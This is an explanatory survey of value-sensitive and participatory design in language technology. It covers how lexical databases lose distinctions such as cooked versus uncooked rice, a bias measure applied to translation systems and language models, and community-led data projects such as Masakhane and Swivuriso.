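Helm and her three colleagues consider diversity a conditional value, worth protecting because it serves justice for speakers, and they object to treating other people's languages as a resource that enriches outsiders. On this view, if speakers would rather use the majority language, their preference should count. Valuing diversity as an end in itself would give developers a reason to push a minority-language tool on them anyway. Koch, Bella and colleagues (2024), in *Layers of technology in pluriversal design*, accept that people value diversity differently and that some care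 more about efficiency.

### Universal values, conflicts and the designer's power

Friedman and colleagues originally claimed that certain values are universal, though cultures put them into practice differently. For example, Inuit living in an igloo preserved some privacy through convention instead of separate rooms. They presented this as an empirical finding and applied it only to some values. Borning and Muller (2012) criticised this account, which Borning had co-written, in *Next steps for value sensitive design*. They said that the method's theory "overclaims" and proposed tempering its position on universal values. They feared that a group that believes in universal values may come to see itself as responsible for upholding them and impose them on others. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche had already objected in 2009 that the method's published list of values privileges those values and may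 lead researchers to overlook others.

Friedman, Hendry and colleagues report in *The future of value sensitive design* (2020) that the field has since taken up many of Borning and Muller's proposals, which included a pluralistic position on values and more context for the lists. It has also become good practice for researchers to state their own background and relevant values.

But researchers still rely on fixed lists. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, collected 112,698 unique social media posts about chatbots and mental health, and had a language model label the values in them from a list of 12. All the posts were in English. The list also left out courtesy, which was in Friedman and colleagues' original list and matters when choosing the right word for a cousin. The model could not label a value missing from the list, however often people mentioned it.

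Critics also say the method has no rule for resolving conflicts between values. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict as a constraint on the design, and to have stakeholders discuss it if supporting one value directly hinders another. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that this leaves designers unable to tell moral values from mere wishes or judge which values matter most. She recommended that designers adopt an explicit ethical theory, and some projects have done so.

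Another reply is to limit what designers decide. The makers of UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how a city will grow under different policies, committed to supporting fairness, accountability and democracy. They left users to weigh other values, such as affordable housing and open space, by choosing which results to compare. The commitment to fairness affected the software, because treating walking fairly as a form of transport required a finer map than modelling cars alone. The developers of a language model could similarly let users choose a dialect or level of formality, but they would still have to pick a default.

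Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, concede that how to balance competing values "is not obvious". One of the 14 methods they describe, value dams and flows, offers a rough rule. Designers watch for features that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, because such opposition can stop people from adopting a system, and they favour features that many people want. The rule is based on what will get a system adopted rather than on whose objection is morally better, so a small, powerful group could block a feature as easily as a small, vulnerable one.

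Designers also keep most of the power. They decide who counts as a stakeholder, which values to pursue and what people meant in interviews. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify which groups they include and to be open about their own values. Doing so makes designers' decisions easier to challenge but does not give anyone else the right to make them. A developer could follow every step and still reach only the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. Borning and Muller recommended that projects consider committing to designing with stakeholders and sharing power with them, which would bring the method closer to participatory design. At a 2016 workshop, some of the method's proponents acknowledged that most projects had still not dealt directly with power.

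The lexical database has the same limitation. Koch and colleagues report that value-oriented design worked well for its data model and language data, but that diversity was harder to secure in laws, business models and everyday use. The project has worked with universities in several countries but has not yet explored co-design with communities outside universities. Koch and colleagues conclude that value-oriented design alone is not enough to decolonise technology, and some communities go further and demand control over their data and tools.

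### Effects on language models

Very little of this literature measures how value-sensitive design affects a language model. Li and colleagues recorded what people said about existing chatbots but did not change one and test the result. Neither Mukhija and colleagues nor Koch and colleagues compared a model built with the method to one built without it.

Two workplace tools for sharing knowledge provide weak evidence, from outside the field, that value-sensitive design helps. The designers of CodeCOOP used the method and recognized early on that people might worry about hurting their reputation by asking a silly question. They addressed this before building the system, and its launch was apparently a success. The makers of BlueReach had thought of reputation only as a reward for sharing knowledge, and discovered the same fear after a disappointing launch. Because this comparison covers only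 two tools, made by different teams, it can't show how much of the difference was due to the method. In 2020, Friedman and colleagues were still asking what metrics would show that value-sensitive design improves computing, and what baseline data researchers should start collecting.

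## Representing words and concepts that have no English equivalent

The effects of a design method are easier to check in a dictionary than in a chatbot, because anyone can look up how a dictionary stores a word. A multilingual lexical database is a dictionary for computers that links words by meaning across many languages. Developers use it for tasks such as translation and identifying which sense of a word a writer intended. Many of these databases are structured in a way that loses distinctions English does not make. The value-sensitive database that Helm and her colleagues helped build is meant to preserve these distinctions.

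### How a hub loses distinctions

Linking 100 languages directly to one another, in both directions, would take 100 × 99 = 9,900 dictionaries. Database builders instead link each language once to a central list of meanings, called a hub. Several large databases use the meanings in Princeton WordNet, an English lexical database, as their hub. Bella and colleagues accept that this was a practical choice, because WordNet covers about 100,000 meanings, far more than similar resources.

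Besides *mchele*, its word for uncooked rice, Swahili has *wali* for cooked rice. Japanese has *kome* for uncooked rice, *gohan* for cooked rice and *genmai* for brown rice. English uses "rice" for all of these, so an English hub ties all five words to one meaning. The database then treats words with the same meaning as equivalents:

*mchele* = rice, and rice = *gohan*, so *mchele* = *gohan*

Each link would be acceptable on its own in a pocket dictionary, but together they make the word for cooked rice a translation of the word for uncooked rice. A recipe translated using the database could then list the wrong ingredient.

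Using a language other than English as the hub causes similar trouble. IndoWordNet links 18 languages of India through Hindi. Tamil and Malayalam each have a word for a mother's sister's elder daughter, but Hindi has only a broader word for a mother's sister's daughter. Giunchiglia, Bella and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representing interlingual meaning in lexical databases* that IndoWordNet can attach both words to the broader Hindi one but cannot record that they mean the same thing.

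### Putting a number on language modelling bias

Bella and colleagues turn language modelling bias, or uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions, into a number:

language modelling bias = standard deviation of performance across languages ÷ mean performance

The standard deviation measures how far the results typically lie from their mean. A bias of 0 means the technology performs equally in every language. Bella and colleagues acknowledge that almost every technology is biased under this definition, because no two languages have equal training data. They are mainly interested in bias that comes from a system's design. Isolating it usually requires retraining the system on balanced data.

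Their example from machine translation uses words for relatives. In December 2021, Google Translate turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into nonsense in four out of five languages. Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian normally use different words for elder and younger brothers, and each time the system chose the word for an elder brother. The Korean version also implied that the speaker was male. Only the Russian translation was correct, because Russian has a general word for brother.

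In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) then tested the system on 50 English sentences about relatives. They arranged the concepts in a hierarchy and counted the steps between the English meaning and the translated one. Mistaking an elder brother for a younger one counts as two steps, one up to "brother" and one down to "younger brother". A gap here is an English term with no equivalent in the other language.

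| Translation from English into | Gaps | Average error in sentences with gaps | Average error in all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.12 |

The last column gives the bias:

mean = (0.34 + 0.38 + 0.90 + 1.06 + 1.12) ÷ 5 = 0.76

standard deviation = √(0.56 ÷ 4) = 0.37

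bias = 0.37 ÷ 0.76 = 0.49

(The 0.56 is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, and the 4 is one less than the number of languages.)

Something besides gaps, perhaps a shortage of training text, must account for much of the difference in error between the languages. Khishigsuren and colleagues think Russian did best because it had the fewest gaps, but Japanese had more gaps than Korean or Mongolian and its average error was less than half of theirs. The averages also imply that sentences with gaps produced under a third of the total error in Mongolian. The system is out of date. By 2024 translation tools had begun to offer correct versions of the "brother" sentence as second or third choices.

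Bella and colleagues also calculated the bias of four lexical databases, based on how well each performed across nine languages. They measured performance as the share of correct links between words that a database's structure can express, using 32 concepts.

| Database | Hub | Links it can express, lowest and highest language | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet | English | 49% to 68% | 0.120 |
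| IndoWordNet | Hindi | 59% to 76% | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | Not tied to one language | 77% to 83% | 0.031 |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, version 2 | Not tied to one language | 86% to 92% | 0.023 |

To measure bias in language models, Bella and colleagues used accuracy figures that Hlavnova and Ruder published in 2023 for questions in 12 languages. All five models came from Google and are now old. The bias was 0.22 for mT5, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.08 for the small, medium and large versions of PaLM, and 0.05 for PaLM 2. The larger models were more even across languages, which appears to support the engineering case. However, Bella and colleagues caution that these figures depend largely on training data and do not isolate the effect of design. The bias also has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100% in every language, and the figures cover only languages with millions of speakers.

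### Problems with the measure

A tool that is equally bad in every language has a bias of zero. BabelNet has no way to record that a language lacks a word, so it missed all 389 links in the test that mark such gaps. Its bias is still only 0.031, because the omission affects each language by a similar amount.

The bias measure depends on how performance is scored, although Bella and colleagues say that dividing by the mean prevents this. Suppose a system is 99% accurate in one language and 98% accurate in another. Its bias is 0.007 if performance means accuracy and 0.47 if it means the error rate. The 0.49 for Google Translate is based on errors and the 0.22 for mT5 on accuracy, so the two can't be compared.

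When the measure is calculated from errors, a system can improve in every language and still appear more biased. If Google had cut its average error by 0.3 in each of the five languages, its measured bias would have risen from 0.49 to 0.81. The measure is therefore useful only alongside average performance, and only for comparing systems on the same test.

Another weakness of the database figures is that the researchers who wrote the test also build a competing database. Giunchiglia and colleagues took the concepts from kinship, rivers, horses and rice, and say they chose them to "amplify phenomena of lexical diversity as much as possible". That choice is reasonable for showing that structures differ, but it exaggerates how often the differences would matter in ordinary text. They also judged what each database's structure could hold rather than what the database contained. In early 2023,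 version 2 of the Open Multilingual Wordnet had no new content, so they worked from published descriptions. BabelNet could keep the eight Chinese words for cousins apart, but it linked most of them to the English "cousin" and left the rest unlinked.

### The Universal Knowledge Core

The competing database is the Universal Knowledge Core (UKC), which the University of Trento maintains. It is built around a network of concepts that belong to no single language. "Uncooked rice" is one concept, linked to the Swahili *mchele* and the Japanese *kome*. It sits below the broader concept "rice", which is linked to the English *rice*, the French *riz* and the Italian *riso*. English has no word for the narrower concept and Swahili has none for the broader one, so the UKC explicitly records a gap for each language.

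An explicit gap records that a language has no word for a concept, while a blank only means that nobody has entered one yet. When a translation program finds a gap, it can use a broader term, which is safe but loses detail, or use the context to choose a narrower one. It can always translate *kome* as "rice", for example, but should translate "rice" as *kome* only if the rice is uncooked.

The UKC can also keep a meaning inside one language until someone works out how it relates to meanings in other languages. *Language Diversity* (Bella, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of words for rice dishes in Kannada, a language of southern India. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024) gives an Arabic phrase that it explains as "halal beef". The phrase literally means "cow meat", so whether it implies halal slaughter probably depends on who is speaking. Keeping such meanings local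 is a sensible precaution, because forcing every culture's vocabulary into one network would repeat the problem of the English hub.

The UKC has a bias of zero on the same test as the other databases, because it can express every type of link in the test and so scores 100% in every language. Bella and colleagues say they expected this, since they designed the UKC to avoid the other databases' limitations. The result confirms that the design meets its specification, but it doesn't measure how useful the database is to people.

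The UKC's contents are much less even. In early 2024 it had about 1.9 million words from over 2,100 languages, but only 7% of its lexicons had more than 1,000 words. Those of the major European languages had over 50,000. Its concepts originally came from Princeton WordNet, and by January 2022 the team had added only about 400 of the 106,000. Bella and colleagues accept that the UKC still reflects an Anglo-Saxon worldview, and are trying to change this by collecting words and lexical gaps from other languages.

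Most work on lexical gaps has concerned kinship. Khishigsuren and colleagues started with the anthropologist George Murdock's 1970 survey of kinship vocabulary, which gave them patterns for 566 languages. They added words from Wiktionary and from speakers of ten languages, then used rules to infer which concepts had no word. For example, they recorded a gap if Wiktionary had no word in a language for a concept or for any broader one. They checked the gaps inferred from Wiktionary with speakers of eight languages, and 99.7% were correct. One of the few mistakes was in Hungarian, which has a word for "grandparent" that was missing from Wiktionary. Such mistakes may be more common in languages with fewer Wiktionary entries, where it is most important to distinguish real gaps from missing data.

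The resulting dataset has 37,370 gaps but only 1,911 words, in 699 languages. It has no words from 531 of those languages, because Murdock's data gave the patterns without the vocabulary. A speaker of one of these languages could look up which kinship concepts their language has no word for, but not its word for "mother's brother".

The number of gaps also depends on what counts as a word. Khishigsuren and colleagues count fixed phrases such as "little brother" as words, but not looser ones such as "female cousin", and they admit that native speakers may disagree about which phrases are fixed. Counting only single words would produce many more gaps in English.

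Even careful researchers make mistakes in languages they don't speak. Bella and colleagues illustrate untranslatable words with the Māori *teina*, which they say means an elder brother when a man says it and an elder sister when a woman does. The word actually refers to younger siblings. Te Aka Māori Dictionary defines it as "younger brother (of a male), younger sister (of a female)" and gives *tuakana* for the elder equivalents. Pollex, a comparative dictionary of Polynesian languages, lists related words for younger siblings in Tongan, Niuean and other languages under the protoform *tahina*.

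Bella and colleagues' general point still holds, because English has no single word for either meaning. But a Māori speaker would have caught the mistake. They thank contributors for examples from Mongolian, Arabic, Setswana and Amazonian languages, but name no one for Māori. Their criticism of teams that can't read the languages they work on also applies to their Māori example.

### How LiveLanguage adds a language

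LiveLanguage is the project through which the UKC's builders work with other institutions to extend it. Its method has six steps:

1. A local institution specifies the project, with advice from LiveLanguage. It starts with the community's goals, then chooses the languages and subjects, the people and the tools.
2. LiveLanguage provides software and training for the institution to use locally.
3. Local collaborators build the lexicon.
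4. The institution publishes the results or puts them to use.
5. If it wishes, it shares them with LiveLanguage, which links the words to the UKC's other languages.
6. The results can then reach users worldwide, which is also optional.

A project's goals affect its later decisions. Bella and colleagues describe a possible project to teach children the minority languages of the Italian Alps, such as Ladin and Cimbrian. It would need everyday vocabulary more than specialist terms, so language teachers and students could do most of the work. German and Italian would serve as bridges between the smaller languages. A project to preserve local culture might instead focus on a single subject, such as food.

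Under LiveLanguage's ethics policy, local communities set their own goals and keep the intellectual property in all the results. Bella and colleagues defend this on practical as well as ethical grounds, arguing that people put more effort into a project that is useful to them. A community can even keep its lexicon private, though the lexicon would then lack the links to other languages that are LiveLanguage's main attraction.

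This is much more control than Meta gave the speakers it recorded, at least on paper. But a local institution holds the rights, which may not represent every speaker. A university in a capital city, for example, might want a research dataset while villagers want a spelling app. Bella and colleagues planned to hand coordination to a nonprofit foundation, with an advisory board that would include experts from various language communities. Koch and colleagues describe the project's efforts to break with colonial habits as "incomplete, experimental", and say those efforts began with Western researchers' dissatisfaction with machine translation.

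### Missing words and missing concepts

A language can lack a word for something its speakers understand. English has no single word for uncooked rice, but English-speaking cooks know what it is. The Scottish Gaelic word *onfhadh* means the raging sound of the sea, and that short explanation conveys at least most of the concept. If a short phrase is enough, the lexical gap may not matter much.

*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) defines a lexical gap as a concept that a language has no single word for, even if its speakers can express it in several words. The paper also suggests that finding gaps amounts to discovering conceptual differences between cultures, which is a much stronger claim. Swahili has separate words for uncooked rice (*mchele*) and cooked rice (*wali*) but no general word for rice, and this hardly shows that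 its speakers fail to see the two as the same food.

Showing that vocabulary affects thought requires experiments on people. In 2007, for example, Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, told two blues apart faster when the colours had different Russian names. A list of lexical gaps can suggest where to run such experiments.

The UKC's builders, Bella and colleagues, don't need the stronger claim because they define linguistic diversity in terms of whether a language can express an idea concisely. Their concern is how much effort communication takes. "My father's elder brother" is fine once but awkward in every sentence of a family story. A short, familiar word may also convey respect or affection that the phrase doesn't.

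Some languages also push speakers to make distinctions that English leaves optional. Hungarian has a word for a brother of any age, *fiútestvér*, but people seldom use it, so natural Hungarian usually requires knowing who is older. Google Translate chose the common word for an elder brother even though the English sentence said he was younger. For developers, then, recording gaps is mainly useful for identifying where word-for-word translation will involve a guess. This is a narrower reason for recording them than preserving ways of thinking, but it is much easier to test.

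Emotion words are harder to match across languages than words for relatives. Relatives can be sorted by sex, age and descent, so it is fairly clear whether a phrase and a word have the same meaning. Jung and colleagues note that theorists don't agree on whether being depressed is a kind of sadness. Even if an English phrase seems to capture a Korean emotion word, bilingual speakers may disagree about whether the two mean the same emotion.

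### Tests on recent language models

Khishigsuren and colleagues tested Google Translate with their kinship data, showing how a database of lexical gaps can be used to evaluate a system. Two studies from 2026 extend this area of research to language models, but both used other word lists instead of the UKC.

Jung and colleagues used language models to find words that have no equivalent in another language. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers took Korean and English emotion adjectives from a dataset that marks which words lack an equivalent, put each one into the sentence "I am X" in its own language, and looked for the closest match in the other language. The closest match was usually weaker for words with no equivalent.

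A classifier based on these similarities flagged 18 of 19 Korean gaps and 26 of 27 English ones. It also flagged many ordinary words, so bilingual speakers would have to check the results. Given a random gap and a random ordinary word, it would pick out the gap 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the UKC's method for kinship, this approach needs no agreed hierarchy of concepts, so it suits emotions. But it relies on a model that works well in both languages, and few non-dominant languages have one.

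In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested whether models can use the right word for a relative. They asked five models with downloadable weights to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Korean and Tamil. The prompts described the relationship in English, for example "father's elder brother". The table shows how often the messages included an accepted term, calculated from the paper's failure counts, and the results of applying Bella and colleagues' formula to those rates.

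| Model | Hindi | Korean | Tamil | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 77% | 67% | 0.07 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55% | 49% | 43% | 0.12 |
| Sarvam-M | 45% | 30% | 47% | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 42% | 31% | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39% | 0% | 35% | 0.87 |

The bias measure can be misleading on its own. In Hindi and Tamil, GPT-OSS succeeded 47 out of 150 times in each language, so its bias across the two is zero even though it failed more than two-thirds of the time. Llama's bias is high because it wrote all its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, which the scoring did not accept. Without Korean, its bias would fall from 0.87 to 0.08, so a developer could make the model look fairer by dropping a language.

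The scoring program was also strict in accepting only exact spellings from a list, so it could reject a valid regional form. It rejected *halmeoni* for a maternal grandmother because the list required *oe-halmeoni*, although Korean families often use the plain word for both grandmothers. It could also be too lenient, because it passed any message that contained the right term, even next to a wrong one. About half of the failed messages contained another kinship term from the list, which suggests that many of the failures were real confusions.

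In Hindi, the models were on average 43 percentage points more accurate for relatives on the father's side than for those on the mother's side, across five matched pairs such as the two grandmothers. Tamil is a useful check because it uses the same word for both sides in four of the five pairs. The gap in Tamil was only 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the Hindi result. The Hindi gap ranged from 3 points for GLM-5.1 to 90 for GPT-OSS.

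The models could often pick out a word that they failed to produce. GPT-OSS was right 91% of the time when it chose from four terms, compared with 36% when it had to write the message. The wrong options were not especially close to the right one, so Pardasani and Singh do not conclude that the model fully knew the vocabulary. Still, a developer who relied on a multiple-choice test would greatly overestimate how often the model will produce the right word for users.

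All the correct answers were in a table of 81 terms, which two native speakers per language had checked. A program could have supplied the right word every time by looking up the relationship in that table. This is a good argument for connecting language models to a lexical database, but neither study tried it or trained a model on such data. A lookup would also work only if the program had the exact relationship as input. People usually write only "my uncle", so the model would have to detect that Hindi requires more information and request it from the user.

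Better models may solve part of the problem without a database. GLM-5.1 was right about twice as often as GPT-OSS and showed almost no preference for the father's side in Hindi. The test did not include the strongest closed models. But Hindi, Korean and Tamil each have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of written text. In a language with little text, the word for a mother's younger brother may be missing from a model's training data, and a list of terms from a few speakers would supply it with little effort.

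## The case for speakers as researchers and data makers

Such a list gets made only if someone who knows the language also knows that a model needs it, and few people know both. At the five main language-technology conferences of 2018, authors gave 2,695 affiliations, of which only five were African institutions. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) argue that the shortage of researchers helps cause the shortage of data, so speakers should do the research themselves. They wrote as members of Masakhane (roughly "we build together" in isiZulu), a community of African language researchers that began in 2019.

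On their account, the scarcity began long before the web. Colonial governments imprisoned some authors for writing novels in their own languages, so fewer books exist in those languages. Fewer people train as researchers because access to universities is low. Both conditions leave less text for web crawlers to collect.

### Five roles in translation research

Nekoto and colleagues divide the work of building a translation system into five roles. Content creators write or record material, and translators put it into another language. Curators decide what goes into a dataset, and technologists build the model. Evaluators judge its translations and tell the technologists what to fix. For English and French, people fill every role. Better tools lead to more translated text, which improves the next tools.

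For many African languages, some roles are unfilled, or the people who fill them have no contact with one another. Content creators may lack a suitable keyboard. A curator who can't read the language won't notice that sentences are paired with the wrong translations or that two spelling systems are mixed together, and the model learns from those mistakes. A technologist may choose methods that suit English but not a language that builds long words from many parts. Evaluators who know no speakers have to rely on automatic scores, which may not suit the language.

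### Masakhane's translation study

Masakhane set out to fill these roles with speakers. It recruited at a machine-learning school, meetups and universities, then through Twitter, workshops and the press. Members needed no qualifications and had no fixed role. For example, a teacher who wanted to translate school materials could learn to train a model and tell content creators what text the model lacked.

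Members followed tutorials on training a translation model with a free online computing service. They met by video every week, voted on the agenda and shared notes for anyone who missed a meeting. Experienced researchers from abroad taught newcomers about the technology and learned from them about the languages.

Within a year, Masakhane had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. In an early survey with only 37 respondents, 86.5% said it had helped them find mentors or collaborators. Over ten members went on to publish at conference workshops. Participants also published 46 benchmarks, each with a trained model, for over 30 African languages that they chose themselves.

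Eleven volunteers then corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends. Nekoto and colleagues say the corrections covered a third of the languages, although the nine they name are closer to a quarter. The table shows BLEU scores out of 100 for the model's output, with the first measured against existing religious translations and the others against the volunteers' corrections.

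| Language | Training examples | Religious text | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 and 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
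| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The religious test greatly overestimated the quality of several models. Their scores dropped even though a corrected version starts from the machine's own wording, which should raise the score. The Dendi model was useless for the survey, and the automatic test would not have shown this. Nekoto and colleagues say the test overestimated quality in every language except Yoruba, but the Shona and Swahili scores did not fall either.

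They attribute the low Igbo survey score to dialect, because the training text mixed several dialects while the evaluator had to choose one. Differences between volunteers may also have mattered, since most languages had only one volunteer. The two volunteers who corrected the Hausa survey agreed only modestly on which sentences were good.

Nekoto and colleagues call the project an experiment, but they judged its success by who took part and what the participants produced. The study had no comparison group, such as similar languages in which an outside team did the work with the same time and money. It shows that people without research training can build and test translation models in dozens of languages, but not that they built better models or finished sooner than outsiders would have.

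The speakers had not created most of the training data either. Most models were trained on JW300, a collection of existing translations made for missionary work. Members had only begun to make new material. A Nigerian team was translating its own stories and theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member was collecting phrases about clothing, songs and prayers with Damara speakers.

### Masakhane in 2026

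Masakhane now also funds other people's work. Its African Languages Hub chose four of the 93 applications to its 2025 call, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*. In January 2026 the hub issued another call for voice data for 18 languages, combined image, text and speech data for 40, and tests of AI in everyday African settings.

In May the Hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org opened a larger programme, LINGUA Africa. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the programme drew more than 800 applications, 85% of them from Africa. The 26 winners include a Tanzanian college building a sign-language dataset and a Nigerian group that wants speech recognition to handle four Hausa dialects. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists five of the winners outside Africa, in the United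 States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

African language research has also grown well beyond the handful of 2018. Its main workshop met for the seventh time in March 2026, and Masakhane's *We're looking for testers* mentions a survey that found about 2,200 papers by 4,900 authors over two decades. Masakhane probably contributed to this growth, but the totals don't show how much it contributed or how many of the authors work in Africa.

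### What participation asks of a research team

Masakhane's members were already speakers, but outside researchers who want to work with a community need other guidance. *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* (Caselli, Cibin and colleagues, 2021) offers nine principles. Caselli and colleagues want researchers to stop treating language as data and think of the people who produce it.

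| Principle | What a team would do |
|---|---|
| Participatory design involves consensus and conflict | Hold workshops where speakers and developers learn from each other, and expect disagreement |
| Design is disordered and unfinished | Let people help imagine the tool before it exists and change it after release |
| Communities are not always fixed in advance | Let new groups join as the project develops |
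| Data and communities are not separate | Involve speakers at every stage |
| Involvement is not scraping | Earn trust, and explain how the data will be used |
| Never stop designing | Build the tool so that a community can adapt it |
| Text is a means, not an end | Judge output by whether it helps people, not by how human it sounds |
| Consent can shade into intrusion | Explain the technology without jargon or condescension, and accept a refusal |
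| Goals, funding and politics must fit together | Mediate between funders and the community |

Caselli and colleagues searched a large archive of language-technology papers for the word "community" and got 100 results. Only nine of those papers engaged with speakers, and none involved them directly in the design. Because 100 is a round number, the search may have stopped there, so the true share could be different. The paper's principles come from the researchers' experience, mostly in Europe, and from two fictional cases. In one, a designer uses GPT-3 to write programmes for a village radio station, but the model cannot write the local dialect and produces stereotypes about the villagers.

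Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, compared the principles with three of their own projects. In one, pairs of Scottish Gaelic speakers held text conversations about museum exhibits, with one acting as guide and the other as visitor. The researchers had largely designed the task in advance, partly because they needed a concrete proposal to win funding. They concluded that the project did not meet the principles on conflict and continuing design. Another project, on online abuse, still had no finished dataset after two years. The researchers agreed that participation had improved all three projects, but they were judging their own work, and the communities had not yet received the planned tools.

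Principles like these don't specify how much power speakers should have. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* addresses this more explicitly with a scale from −1 to 4, which it uses to rate 111 papers on sign-language translation.

| Level | Who makes the decisions | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| −1, denigration | Hearing researchers, without signers and sometimes against their interests | 83 |
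| 0, neglect | Hearing researchers, who ignore signers' interests | 13 |
| 1, learning about | Hearing researchers, who ask for signers' opinions but need not use them | 13 |
| 2, learning from | Hearing researchers, who take those opinions seriously | 2 |
| 3, learning together | Researchers and signers, mostly by consensus | 0 |
| 4, learning as one | A joint team of deaf and hearing researchers and signers | 0 |

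In one paper at the lowest level, 11 hearing people learned some American Sign Language in a three-hour tutorial, and researchers recorded them signing as data. However, 79 of the 83 papers at that level had no direct effect on signers, and many only compared translation models, so "denigration" is a harsh word for them. The ratings also depart from the scale's definitions, because some papers in which signers recorded data are rated level 0, which is meant for papers where signers have no role. The papers came from two technical reviews, which may have missed more collaborative work. Even so, it is telling that signers shared in decisions in none of the 111 papers.

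To reach level 4, a team would have to involve deaf researchers and signers while it was still choosing the problem, give deaf researchers senior positions, and budget for interpreters from the start. At the highest of level 4's three grades, signers take part equally at every stage and represent the diversity of their community.

The COACT guide by Petti and colleagues is more practical. It divides a project into five stages:

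1. **Planning.** The team finds out who has an interest in the project, what they need and which tools already exist. It also obtains ethical approval.
2. **Fieldwork.** Researchers learn about local life through interviews and group discussions. They decide with the community whether to build anything and, if so, agree on who will own the data.
3. **Development.** Speakers help collect and label data, choose a model and decide how to test it.
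4. **Deployment.** The team tries the tool with a small, willing group, then releases it with local partners.
5. **Maintenance.** The team secures money for running costs and trains local people who want to take over.

The second and fifth stages differ most from ordinary research, which usually begins with a decision to build something and ends with publication. Petti and colleagues based the guide on published work in English and have not yet tested it with communities. Their main example of broad consultation is M-PESA, an African money-transfer service with 51 million customers. Its early workshops included banks, regulators, charities and suppliers, so its success is weak evidence for involving ordinary users.

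### Swivuriso: 3,000 hours of South African speech

*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger data project run mainly from South African institutions. It recorded about 3,000 hours of speech from more than 2,300 people in seven languages, including isiZulu, Setswana and Tshivenda. Local coordinators managed the recordings and supported the speakers.

For each language, a team, usually of three people including a lead, wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in that language, reviewed one another's work, and adapted the topics to South African life. They learned to write questions that invite more than a one-word answer, such as why a fruit is someone's favourite. For other recordings, speakers read aloud sentences from magazines, government publications, Wikipedia and goat-keeping manuals. Speakers were paid, and recording mostly took place at home, in sessions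 of up to 20 minutes. The language teams checked the recordings before trained annotators transcribed them.

The sentences taken from existing sources caused more trouble than the questions. In one case the transcript was in English, but the speaker had translated part of it into isiZulu while reading, so the test penalised a model for writing down what the speaker said. Across all seven languages, a model trained on the data got 18.2% of words wrong in scripted speech and 15.8% in answers to the teams' questions. In Tshivenda, the error rate was lower for scripted speech, at 6.7% compared with 15.2% for answers.

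Training on Swivuriso cut the Setswana error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from 223% to 13%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert words that nobody said. Marivate and colleagues also compared Swivuriso with NCHLT, an older collection of recordings of people reading aloud. A model trained on Swivuriso got 29% of words wrong on the NCHLT test, while one trained on NCHLT got 71% wrong on Swivuriso. The variety of Swivuriso's speech may explain the gap, but its clips are also several times longer, so its model was probably trained on far more speech.

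Local coordination did not produce a balanced sample. People under 30 made about two-thirds of the recordings and people over 60 made 0.4%, which is a serious gap in a dataset partly meant for healthcare. The speakers also had less say than the language teams, since they answered questions but did not design the project.

Swivuriso has 250 to 500 hours of speech per language, compared with the planned ten or so in Meta's speech project. More hours helped, but with diminishing returns. In isiXhosa, the error rate fell from 40% with 50 hours of training speech to 26% with 150 and 24% with 250. In Tshivenda, it stopped improving after 150 hours. A funder could therefore probably help more people by recording 150 hours in each of three languages than 450 in one.

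### Scale and unpaid work

Volunteer research may not be able to cover thousands of languages, and it relies on people who can afford to work without pay. The 11 evaluators in Masakhane's study gave their own time and sometimes their relatives' time. A small community has fewer people to share the work. Sign-language researchers report "research fatigue" among signers who receive repeated requests and see little benefit.

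Even when speakers are willing, someone has to turn what they say into a form developers can use. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who do this job and found that messy information about people's lives is inherently hard to fit into machine learning.

One reply is to pay participants. Caselli and colleagues say that projects should recognise participation as labour, and Swivuriso's speakers were paid. LINGUA Africa offers some winners grants of $50,000 to $250,000 with computing credits and others only the credits, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). But a grant to an institution doesn't guarantee fair pay for the speakers it recruits.

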